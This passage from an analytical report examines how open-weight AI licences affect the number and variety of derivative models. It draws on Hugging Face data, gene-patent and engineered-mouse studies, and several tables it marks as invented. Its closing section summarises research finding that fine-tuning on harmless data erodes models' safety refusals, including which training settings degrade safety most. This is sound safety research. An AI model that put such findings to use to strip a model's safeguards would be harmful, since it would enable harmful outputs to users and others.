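| Alibaba, August 2026, reported by Rai | Alibaba's own count | Over 300,000 |

Hugging Face's two March figures differ by tens of thousands only because one uses a broader definition. Alibaba may include models on other sites, such as ModelScope, but it did not explain its method in the statement Rai reported.

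Repackaged files account for part of the difference between Hugging Face's numbers and the ATOM data. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen itself. If the total of 151,448 includes all these conversions, they make up about 19% of it. Lambert and Brand would have excluded all of them. Their narrower count is a better measure of how much new work people do on a model, but it does not measure what a different licence would have changed.

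### Heavily modified models with restrictive licences

Several models have many derivatives despite restrictive licences. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 Hugging Face data, the image model FLUX.1 [dev] had more direct derivatives than any other model, although its licence forbids commercial use. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, had also released a faster version, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0, so people who wanted a permissive licence could use that instead.

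FLUX.1 [dev] has many derivatives despite its ban on commercial use, which is consistent with people weighing the benefits of publishing against the drawbacks. Many people who train image adapters do it for fun, the training is cheap, and the ban doesn't affect those who never planned to sell their work. The model might still have had more derivatives under an Apache licence, and most of the additional ones would have been commercial.

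Stable Diffusion, with its RAIL licence, is an earlier example. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1,747 demonstration apps on Hugging Face used Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2023, more than used any other model. An app that runs a model is not a derivative, but its maker faces some of the same legal questions.

By the launch of Gemma 4, Google had counted more than 100,000 Gemma variants, all made under its older terms. Four months later, Hugging Face counted only 82,506 derivatives of all Google's models, which is hard to reconcile with Google's figure. Google may have used a broader definition or included other sites. Even so, tens of thousands of people were evidently willing to build on Gemma under the old terms.

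The French developer Mistral is stronger evidence that a permissive licence isn't enough to keep a large share of derivatives. Mistral released its early models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0, and its share of new derivatives reached 57% in December 2023. Meta overtook it the following year with Llama 3, which had a custom licence. By February 2026, the European share in the ATOM data, which covers only Mistral and Hugging Face's own small models, had fallen to 4%.

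Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success partly to a "permissive license", although Meta's naming rule and use policy make the licence restrictive by the definition used here. Many developers may likewise consider a licence permissive enough if it lets them modify the model and sell the result. If so, a ban on commercial use would deter far more of them than a naming rule or a threshold of 700 million users.

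### Other explanations for Qwen's lead

Model capability is the most obvious alternative explanation. Interconnects, the newsletter where Lambert and Brand work, argues that Chinese models have spread mainly because they are the smartest open ones available. It lists licences among the "second order issues", along with model sizes, documentation and support for developers. This is an informed opinion rather than an estimate, but the shift from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen is consistent with it.

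Model size also affects the number of derivatives, because few people can afford to fine-tune a very large model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in the ATOM data, and Alibaba publishes many models in that range. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

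DeepSeek's MIT licence is at least as permissive as Apache. Its models account for 47% of downloads of models with over 250 billion parameters, but Lambert and Brand describe its success as heavy use of a few flagship models rather than a broad set of derivatives. For a hobbyist with one graphics card, the size of DeepSeek's main models is a bigger obstacle than any licence.

Frequent releases also help. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. A developer that publishes new models every few months can keep attracting people who would otherwise move on. The AI Wire says that the August report attributes Qwen's lead to its steady releases, range of sizes and Apache licences. Because Qwen offers all three together, it isn't possible to tell from its lead alone how much the licence contributed.

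Comparing derivative counts between countries also does not isolate the effect of licensing if the countries' models differ in scale. The Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT reports that Hugging Face found a widening gap between Chinese and American laboratories in both the scale and the licensing of their open models.

A model's age can distort the comparison even more. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted a formula for the growth of scientific citations to the number of fine-tunes a model has after t months:

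c(t) = exp(λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Here λ represents the model's appeal, μ how long it takes to catch on and σ how gradually interest spreads over time. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With the illustrative values λ = 7, μ = ln 6 and σ = 1, the formula gives 32 fine-tunes after six months and 422 after eighteen. If two equally appealing models were six and eighteen months old on the day they were counted, the older one would therefore have 13 times as many fine-tunes. Bhandari and colleagues found that the curve fitted most models reasonably well but fitted sudden jumps badly.

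In the same study, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes, so a simple average of fine-tunes per model for each type of licence is unreliable. Relicensing one of those 52 models could shift the average for permissive or restrictive models considerably, even if no developer changed their behaviour.

Osborne and colleagues compared activity on about 340,000 repositories, grouped by licence. Those with permissive licences had the most likes, downloads, discussions and edits, followed by those with restrictive licences and then those with none. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample that large even trivial differences usually are. The licences also may not have caused the differences. A careful developer is more likely to choose a licence, write good documentation and build something people want, while a repository without a licence may just be a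 test that someone uploaded and forgot.

### Comparing sizes of Qwen2.5

A better design compares models that one developer released at the same time under different licences. Qwen2.5 is an example. Its 3-billion-parameter model has a research-only licence, while the next smaller and next larger models have Apache licences. The three also share much of their training method. If the research-only licence deters people from making derivatives, the 3-billion-parameter model should have fewer than the counts for the other two would suggest.

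The ideal data would be monthly derivative counts for each model, with the same filters for all three. Download totals from Lambert and Brand, taken on 23 May 2026, permit a rougher version. The instruction-tuned models had these totals:

| Model | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 175 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Non-commercial research | 89.4 million |
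| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million |

To estimate what the 3-billion model would have had under Apache, one can draw a straight line between its neighbours on logarithmic scales. Its position between them is

w = ln(3 / 1.5) / ln(7 / 1.5) = 0.45

and the expected number of downloads is 175^0.55 × 133.8^0.45, or about 155 million. The real total of 89.4 million is 42% lower. This looks like a substantial licence effect.

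The same calculation for Qwen3 gives reason to doubt that the licence caused the shortfall. Alibaba released the 0.6-billion, 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0, so their licences can't explain any difference between them. They had 108 million, 39.4 million and 46.3 million downloads respectively. Interpolating between the smallest and largest of the three gives an expected 68 million for the 1.7-billion model, and the real total is again 42% lower.

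The exact match is a coincidence, but the second gap shows that a model can fall far below the line even when its licence is no different. People may prefer the smallest size for automatic testing and a larger one for quality, which leaves fewer reasons to choose a size in between. The Qwen2.5 numbers therefore neither establish a licence effect nor rule one out. Downloads also include automated requests, which have little to do with interest in publishing a fine-tune.

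Real derivative counts would remove the problem with downloads, but companies that switch from the 3-billion model to one of its neighbours would still raise the counts it is compared against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model would have had 1,000 derivatives under Apache, and that the non-commercial licence drives 200 companies away from the 3-billion model. Of these, 75 choose the smaller model, 75 choose the larger one and 50 give up.

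| Model | All under Apache | Middle model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 1,075 |
| 3 billion | 1,000 | 800 |
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 1,075 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,950 |

A researcher comparing 800 with 1,075 would conclude that the licence had reduced derivatives by 26%. It actually reduced derivatives of the 3-billion model by 20%, and the total across all three models by only 1.7%. The last figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use a licence to limit the overall number of derivatives.

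Counting company and individual uploads separately would help, because a non-commercial clause should reduce uploads by companies much more than uploads by hobbyists. If both groups avoided the middle size equally, its size or quality would be a more likely reason than its licence. Uploader names on Hugging Face would allow a rough version of this test, although company employees can publish from personal accounts.

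### Comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 3 under restrictive terms in March 2025 and dropped those terms for Gemma 4, released in April 2026. A researcher could compare how many derivatives each model gained in its first six months, a period that ended for Gemma 4 at the start of October 2026.

The simple difference would include the growth of the whole platform. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models between January and August 2026. To account for this, the researcher could compare Gemma with a family that kept the same licence, such as Qwen3 and its successor, Qwen3.5. The counts below are invented because comparable figures for the real models don't seem to be public.

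| Family | Older version, first six months | Newer version, first six months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new licence | 10,000 | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, same licence | 20,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |

Dividing the ratios gives 1.6 / 1.4 = 1.14. If the two families would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the new licence increased Gemma's derivatives by 14%.

That assumption is doubtful, because Google changed much more than the licence. Google said at launch that its 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 ranked third among open models on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare chatbots' answers. All the new models handle video, and the two smallest also accept speech. Google designed those two for phones and chose the larger sizes to fit on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. Any of these changes could attract developers who had no objection to the old terms.

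In the invented example, a modest technical improvement would be enough to erase the result. If better performance and hardware fit gave Gemma 4 an extra 10% over Qwen, the remaining licence effect would be 1.14 / 1.10, or about 4%. An advantage of 20% would turn the estimated effect negative. The researcher would have to measure the value of the technical changes more accurately than anyone has so far.

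A licence change on an existing model would be a much cleaner test, because the weights would stay the same. Microsoft did this in early 2024 when it moved its small Phi-2 model from a research licence to MIT. A researcher could compare the number of new Phi-2 derivatives before and after the change with the numbers for similar models of the same age. A single case would still be weak evidence, partly because the announcement itself draws attention to the model. With twenty or thirty such changes, a researcher could begin to separate the effect of the licence from that of the publicity.

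### Licence changes in software

There are many more licence changes to study in software. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, June 2026) analysed about 23,600 projects that had switched between permissive and restrictive licences. It compared each project's activity in the year after the project adopted its first licence with activity in the year after it adopted its latest. It then tested whether the change in activity differed by the direction of the switch, controlling for programming language, age and several other factors.

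Projects that moved to a permissive licence had about 10% higher odds of gaining downstream use than those that moved away from one. Other results varied greatly by programming language. C and C++ projects had about 23% lower odds of an increase in commits (recorded code changes) after moving to a permissive licence, while Python projects had roughly double the odds of an increase in files. A permissive licence can evidently help others reuse a project without encouraging more work on it.

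The 10% figure compares two kinds of licence switch with each other, not with projects that kept their licences. It also does not estimate how many additional projects reuse the code. The statistical models explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in outcomes, so most of that variation had other causes.

Jahanshahi and colleagues call licence changes natural experiments because developers make them deliberately, but that makes the effect of the licence harder to isolate. A project's owners might choose a permissive licence because a large company has already promised to use the code, and any increase in downstream use would then be partly due to the promise.

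The comparison with AI models has further limits. The restrictive group in the study consists mainly of copyleft licences, which let people sell modified versions, so it provides little evidence about non-commercial clauses. The dataset also treats a project and its forks as one project, so downstream use means that another project relies on the code. This is closer to an application using Llama than to someone publishing a modified Llama.

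One example in the study does resemble the 2026 model licences. In 2021 the makers of the search software Elasticsearch replaced its Apache licence with terms that stopped cloud companies from selling it as a managed service. Amazon responded with a major fork of the last Apache version, called OpenSearch. A company could do the same with the last permissive version of a model, but it would need the money to keep training the model.

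### Celera's genes and gene patents

Research on the human genome has come closer to isolating the effect of restrictions. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) examined genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but it restricted redistribution and required commercial users to negotiate a licence. The public project resequenced these genes and had made all of them freely available by 2003.

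Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced first, and followed Celera's genes as the company's restrictions lapsed. The restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development, such as new diagnostic tests, by about 20% to 30%. Some of the shortfall persisted after the data became free, perhaps because researchers had already built up knowledge about other genes.

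Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found a different result for gene patents. Patented genes had attracted more research even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so approval depends partly on luck. With both methods, they found that patents had no important effect on later research or products.

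Both results can be right. Celera controlled access to its data by contract, whereas a patent application publishes the information, and many academic researchers pay little attention to patents. Open-weight models share features of both cases. Their licences resemble Celera's terms in wording and in their reliance on contract, but anyone can download the weights of most models and ignore the conditions. The Celera result is probably more relevant to companies that review licences, while the patent result seems more relevant to hobbyists.

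The patent study also shows why comparing popular models can mislead. A developer may attach commercial terms to a model because it expects heavy demand, as Alibaba and Moonshot did with their flagships in 2026. The restricted model could then have more derivatives than a permissive one even if the licence deterred people. Sampat and Williams could use the chance assignment of patent applications to examiners, but no similar chance process determines which licence a model gets.

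Researchers who needed a particular Celera gene could not replace it with another, so the work they gave up was often never done. A company that dislikes Gemma 3's terms can use Qwen instead. When a good substitute exists, a restricted model could therefore lose a larger share of its derivatives than Celera's 20% to 30%, while the total number of derivatives across all models could fall by much less.

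## Whether restrictions reduce the variety of derivatives

The variety of derivatives can mean how many model families people build on, how wide a range of purposes and languages a family covers, or how much the models' answers differ. Variety and number can change by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. For example, if a company builds on Qwen instead of Gemma 3 because of Google's terms, the number of derivatives stays the same, but more of them are based on Qwen.

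### The effective number of families

A plain count gives a family with three derivatives the same weight as one with 100,000. The effective number of families takes size into account:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where pᵢ is family i's share of all derivatives and k is the number of families. Four families with 25% each give N = 4. If one family has 97% and the other three have 1% each, N is only 1.06. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is.

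In February 2026 Qwen had 69% of new language-model derivatives and Meta 11%. Lambert and Brand put Google's share at about 10% over the period from May 2025 to March 2026. If Google had that share in February too, and five other families split the last 10% evenly, then

N = 1 / (0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10² + 5 × 0.02²) = 1 / 0.50 = 2.0

New derivatives were therefore about as concentrated as if they had been split evenly between two families. The assumption about the last 10% hardly matters, because Qwen's 69% share alone keeps N, the effective number of families, below 1 / 0.69², or about 2.1.

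February may have been unusual because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. If Qwen had 40%, Meta and Google 10% each, and ten smaller families 4% each, N would be 5.1.

The shares are also calculated by developer, so all Qwen derivatives count as one family, although strictly each Qwen base model has its own. If Qwen's derivatives were spread evenly over six base models, counting each base model separately would raise N to nearly 10. The lower figure, calculated by developer, is more useful if a developer's models share most of their training data and methods, and the higher one is more useful if they don't.

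A permissive licence on the leading family doesn't guarantee variety. In August 2024, when Meta's share peaked at 44% under its custom licence, N must have been between 2.5 and 5.2, whatever the other shares were. In February 2026, when the leading family was mostly under Apache, N was at most 2.1. Model quality and release schedules also changed between those dates, so the comparison doesn't show that Meta's licence encouraged variety.

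Downloads follow a similar pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calculated the index for Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Concentration fell sharply after Stable Diffusion's release, as thousands of people made adapters and fine-tunes, and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen took a larger share of downloads. Stable Diffusion had a restrictive licence, while DeepSeek's models and most of Qwen's had permissive ones. The low cost of training an image adapter probably explains more of the earlier fall than any licence does.

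The result also depends on whether a download is credited to the uploader or the original developer. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which mainly repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6%. Counting it as a separate source would make the field look more varied than it is.

### When developers switch families

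How a restriction affects N depends on which model family adopts it and where departing developers go. The table uses invented numbers. In each case, family A adopts a restrictive licence and loses 60 derivatives.

| Case | Before (A, B) | After (A, B) | Change in total | N before | N after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal families, 45 of the 60 move to B | 100, 100 | 40, 145 | −7.5% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
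| Equal families, nobody moves | 100, 100 | 40, 100 | −30% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| A is dominant, 45 of the 60 move to B | 160, 40 | 100, 85 | −7.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With two equal families, switching prevents most of the fall in the number of derivatives but reduces their variety further. If nobody switches, the total falls by 30% but N falls only to 1.7. A researcher who measured only the total would therefore conclude that the restriction does almost no harm when there is a good substitute.

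The same restriction increases variety if the dominant family adopts it. In February 2026, Qwen had 69 of every 100 derivatives and Meta had 11. If Qwen lost 20 of its 69, and 15 of those moved to the other families in proportion to their size, the total would fall by 5% and N would rise from 2.0 to 3.1. If Meta instead lost six of its 11, and five of those moved to Qwen, the total would fall by 1% and N would drop to 1.7.

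Alibaba's revenue threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is unlikely to spread derivatives across more developers' models, because people who object to it can stay in the Qwen family by using the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. A restriction could have that effect only if it covered the small models that most people modify and rival developers offered good alternatives.

### Purposes and languages within a family

A family can have thousands of derivatives that all do much the same thing. The formula for N can also measure variety within a family, using shares of purposes or languages instead of shares of families. If 70% of a family's derivatives are for chat, 20% for coding and 10% for translation, the effective number of purposes is 1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 1.9.

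Laufer and colleagues found signs that fine-tunes of the same parent tend to change in the same direction. They compared the metadata on models' Hugging Face pages, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Two fine-tunes of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If changes were random, each fine-tune would on average be closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune.

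The number of listed languages also tends to fall, from many for base models with large families to one or a few for their fine-tunes, most often English. Over 75% of the models that list any language include English, and 4.4% include Chinese, the second most common. Specialisation can increase a family's variety if developers choose different languages, such as Basque and Yoruba, but it adds little if most choose English.

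Declared tasks vary more, though developers often find the same new purposes for models. In 23% of parent and fine-tune pairs, the two models had different declared tasks. But 95% of these changes fitted a single ordering, from general tasks, such as extracting features from text, towards generation and classification.

All of these results are based on metadata, so they don't measure how the models behave. A medical assistant and a fine-tune that insults its users could both be tagged "English" and "text generation". An "English" tag may mean only that the new training data was in English, and the model may still answer well in French. Training software can also fill in some of a model's page automatically, which would make two fine-tunes look alike even if their answers differed.

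Laufer and colleagues' comparison also pools model families regardless of licence, so it can't show whether restrictions make a family less varied. Some use restrictions are meant to reduce variety. If Google's terms prevent someone from publishing a sexually explicit chatbot based on Gemma 3, the family covers one fewer purpose, as Google intended.

A researcher comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 could also measure the effective number of declared purposes and languages among each model's derivatives. Technical differences between the models would still confound the comparison, but if the licence mattered, business uses should have grown faster than hobby uses.

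### Differences in what models produce

Comparing answers to the same prompts would measure behaviour directly. One simple score is the average difference between pairs of models:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of models, dᵢⱼ is the share of prompts on which models i and j give different answers, and the sum covers every pair. Suppose models A and B are fine-tunes of Qwen and differ on 10% of prompts, while model C comes from another family and differs from each of them on 50%. D is then (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.37.

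If a licence stops someone from publishing C, D falls to 0.1, but if it stops B instead, D rises to 0.5 because the remaining two models are very different. Either restriction removes one derivative, and the rise in D doesn't help anyone who wanted to use B, so D needs to be read alongside the number of models. The comparison should also allow for chance, because many models give different answers when someone repeats the same prompt.

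Provenance tests give indirect evidence about these differences. In its benchmarks of small models, the output test by Nikolić and colleagues identified most of the derivatives, which had evidently kept enough of the base model's behaviour to be recognisable. Another fine-tune of Qwen therefore probably adds less variety than the first fine-tune of an unrelated model.

Unrelated families can also resemble each other, because developers train on much of the same web text or on outputs from the same teacher model. N counts these families separately, however similar their answers are. A ban on distillation might preserve some variety by stopping several developers from copying one teacher's style. But it would also stop a developer from using a strong teacher to make a small model for a neglected language, so its overall effect is unclear.

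### A Kurdish voice that others may not be able to adapt

A derivative for a small language has almost no effect on the effective number of families. If a new family has 0.1% of all derivatives, it adds 0.000001 to the sum of squared shares. But the derivative may be the only usable model for speakers of that language.

Central Kurdish has about 8 million speakers and very little speech technology. A research team recently released three Central Kurdish text-to-speech models and more than 35 hours of recordings. Asadpour (2026) reviewed the files and their licence in *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*. For each voice, the team had separately fine-tuned F5-TTS, a speech model trained on Chinese and English. Training took two days on one graphics card, and about eleven hours of audiobook recordings were enough for a good voice.

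Both the models and the recordings have a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. The ban on commercial use comes from the F5-TTS weights, which were already non-commercial, although the accompanying code is under the MIT licence. The audiobooks' writers and narrators required the ban on sharing modified versions, and allowed the team to use their work only on those terms.

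Changing the licence on F5-TTS would therefore solve only part of the problem. A company might be able to sell a screen reader with one of the voices if the audiobook owners also agreed, but a linguist still couldn't freely share a version for another Kurdish variety. If the owners dropped only their ban on modified versions, the linguist could share that version, but the company still couldn't sell its screen reader. Asadpour suggests asking the owners to exempt modified models but keep the recordings under the current terms.

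According to Asadpour, it is legally uncertain whether people may publish a version with an additional speaker, adapt a voice to another variety or convert the weights for use on a phone. Outsiders also can't be sure they may publish even small fixes. For example, the released script replaces any unbroken number of nine or more digits with a placeholder and never restores the number, which would take two lines of code to fix. The makers of a web demo state that they use the models unmodified, but they store the weights at lower precision, which a strict reader might call a modification.

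The alternatives are limited. The team's paper mentions an earlier Central Kurdish system whose developers released neither the model nor the data, and multilingual models from Meta that can't clone a voice. A developer who dislikes the terms on an English chatbot can choose another within minutes, but one who objects to the terms on these Kurdish voices may have to start again with new recordings.

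Asadpour didn't count abandoned derivatives. The licence also isn't the only obstacle. The settings file lists eight graphics processors where the team used one, and the public dataset doesn't mark which recordings the team reserved for testing. Poor instructions could deter a community group before it read the licence. The team can correct the instructions alone, but it needs the audiobook owners' agreement to change the licence terms.

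For a volunteer making a free Kurdish voice, the ban on sharing modified versions is a more serious problem than the non-commercial clause.

### Easier access to engineered mice

Medical research provides the closest causal evidence on restrictions and variety. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered laboratory mouse. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments, limited the exchange of mice between laboratories and gave the company a share of the revenue from any later commercial product.

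Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed most of these conditions for academic researchers, in 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in 1999 for Onco mice. Universities got a simple, free licence, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, supplied the mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used this change to study what researchers did with the mice.

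The researchers matched 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them and followed about 432,000 later citations of those papers. The agreements affected 130 of the mice. Most of the others were knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah held a patent on the method for making them but never enforced it, so access to those mice didn't change.

The comparison works roughly like this:

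R = (affected mice after / before) ÷ (other mice after / before)

If citations of an affected mouse rose from 10 to 13 a year while citations of similar mice stayed at 20, R would be 1.30, an increase of 30%. Murray and colleagues estimated R with a statistical model that also adjusted for each paper's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. Citations are a better measure of use here than in most fields, because researchers normally cite the original paper when they use the mouse.

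They measured variety by checking whether each citing paper had a senior author, institution, journal or subject keyword that hadn't appeared in earlier citations of the same mouse. The keyword and journal results below come from *Économie de la science*, lecture slides by team member Aghion (2016).

| Annual count | New to that mouse | Seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
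| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Total citations rose by 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period and 43% later. More people used the mice, including in subjects where nobody had used them before.

The keyword result is less certain than it looks in the table. Murray and colleagues counted each keyword once per mouse per year, so ten extra papers on a familiar subject might not raise the count for old keywords. Aghion also reports a check that allows citations of the affected mice to follow their own trend. In that check, new keywords show no significant immediate jump but then grow about 5% a year faster than before. The figure for old keywords is nearly the same, at 4.5%, though it isn't significant. The evidence that new researchers arrived is stronger than the evidence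 that they studied a wider range of subjects.

Some researchers may have switched from Knock-out mice to the newly available mice, which would reduce citations in the comparison group and exaggerate R. This bias is probably small. The affected mice each received about 12 to 15 citations a year, so a 30% increase means roughly 500 extra citations a year for the whole group. Even if all 500 came from the 2,041 other mice, those mice would lose only about 1% of their citations.

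Murray and colleagues explain the result with a model of researchers who choose their own projects. Let α be the chance that the scientist already working on an idea wants to take its obvious next step, and φ the chance that, if not, someone else finds the idea and takes it up. The chance that anyone pursues it is then α + (1 − α)φ. With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, this is 70%, compared with 50% if nobody else has access. Derivatives of AI models often arise the same way. F5-TTS's developers trained it on Chinese and English, and another team built a Kurdish voice from it.

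### How far the mouse results apply to models

DuPont's licence terms closely resemble those of some model licences. LG's ownership of EXAONE derivatives is even more demanding than DuPont's share of later revenue, and AI2's former licences, like DuPont's, asked users to disclose what they had made. In both fields, the owner of a general-purpose tool can't foresee every use for it, so the mouse study is reasonable evidence that terms like LG's reduce the variety of academic work on a model.

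The mouse study is less informative about non-commercial licences. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* describes terms that opened the mice to research without reducing DuPont's ability to profit from commercial applications. FLUX.1 [dev] already has similar terms, since researchers can modify it freely and companies have to pay. The study measured the effect of giving academics that freedom, so it doesn't show what would have happened if companies had gained it too.

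Restricted models are also easier to get. Anyone can download most of them in minutes, whereas before 1998 a laboratory often couldn't get a Cre-lox mouse at all, and developing a new strain took at least 18 months. Onco mice are a better comparison, because researchers could get them but risked a lawsuit, especially over applied work. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying them since 1992 in defiance of DuPont.

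Citations rose by 27% for Onco mice and 47% for Cre-lox mice. The Onco increase came mainly in applied journals, while the Cre-lox increase came in basic research. Aghion concludes that exploration of new directions grew most where researchers had previously lacked access. If models follow the Onco pattern, a more permissive licence would mainly bring more commercial products and have a weaker effect on experimental derivatives, which people are already making.

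The study also measured variety separately for each mouse. A cancer researcher who began using a Cre-lox mouse counted as new to that mouse even if she had dropped an equally unusual project to do so. Research as a whole might therefore have become less varied than the results suggest. Similarly, if a model gained new kinds of derivative by drawing developers away from smaller model families, counting only that model's derivatives could overstate the variety across all models.

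Licensors can argue that restrictions increase variety by funding more base models. If companies can't charge large users, some may keep their weights private, and outsiders can't build derivatives from a model they can't download. Murray and colleagues' theory includes a version of this argument, because openness lets later researchers capture value that would otherwise go to those who did the early work. But in the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that easier access didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

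That finding is reassuring for academic science, where grants pay for much of the work and researchers gain from being cited. It is weaker evidence about companies that spend heavily on training and hope to earn the money back. If Meta released Muse Spark Open because of the $20 million threshold, after keeping its first Muse Spark model closed, then a restrictive licence gave developers a model family they wouldn't otherwise have had.

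## What modification does to a model's safety

A derivative can be more or less safe than the model it came from. Researchers usually measure the difference by giving both models the same harmful requests and comparing the answers. If h is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, the change is

d = h(derivative) − h(base)

and a positive d means the derivative is less safe. Across many derivatives, d has a mean, a spread around the mean and a tail of models that became much worse. If the mean is high, a licence that discourages derivatives in general could prevent harm. If the mean is near zero and most of the harm comes from the tail, the licence would have to deter the particular people who make the worst models.

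### Training on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the training data is harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 330 requests based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. One pass of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised the rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. The rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca.

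Larger learning rates and smaller batches of examples also generally did more damage to safety. People whose computers have little memory often use small batches, so a hobbyist's model may lose more safety than a company's model trained on the same data.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, using five random seeds, and measured how often the resulting models complied with 440 unsafe requests. Their experiments produced 150 fine-tuned versions in all. Compliance rose substantially with every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests between models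 that differed only in their seed. A developer who tests a single run could therefore easily misjudge the effect of the training.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of the human-written ones. Its safety fell only slightly, which suggests the damage comes mainly from new content rather than from the training process itself. *DataShield* (2026) adds that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but makes it more compliant in general. If that is right, much of the original safety training remains in the weights, and repairing a derivative may take fairly little effort.

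*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team at Canada's National Research Council, found more mixed results. The team fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. For the four datasets where they could check answers automatically, they picked the version of each model that did best at its task, as a developer would. They then asked each selected version 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the replies. The table gives the change in the harmfulness rate in percentage points, calculated from their published rates.

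| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before fine-tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | +1.8 | +1.8 | −18.6 | +0.2 |
| Science with reasoning | +1.4 | −1.5 | −12.9 | −1.1 |
| Multiple-choice science | +1.3 | +1.4 | +21.7 | +29.0 |
| True-or-false reading | +7.8 | +2.7 | −21.8 | +0.3 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases. The median change was 1.3 points and the mean was 0.8, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

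Even the sign of the mean change is uncertain. The two largest increases are probably measurement errors. The Qwen models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they often replied to harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Without those two cases, the mean change is −2.7 points, which would be a slight improvement in safety. But Qwen 4B's large improvement after the true-or-false task may be an error in the other direction.

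The two Canadian studies also measured different things. The earlier one measured compliance, and a compliant answer can be harmless. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a Llama fine-tune and a Mistral fine-tune both complied, but the Llama model gave a dull remark about the economy and the Mistral model gave a list of abuse. In the later study, Llama 1B became less harmful during training on Alpaca even as its compliance rose. The conclusion can also depend on the test questions. After mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than its base model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

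### Derivatives that people have published

Few models on Hugging Face closely resemble the ones in these experiments, because their makers use varied data and methods. Han and Takahashi (2026) tested some Hugging Face models in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They chose a varied, well-documented group, including seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, from about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models.

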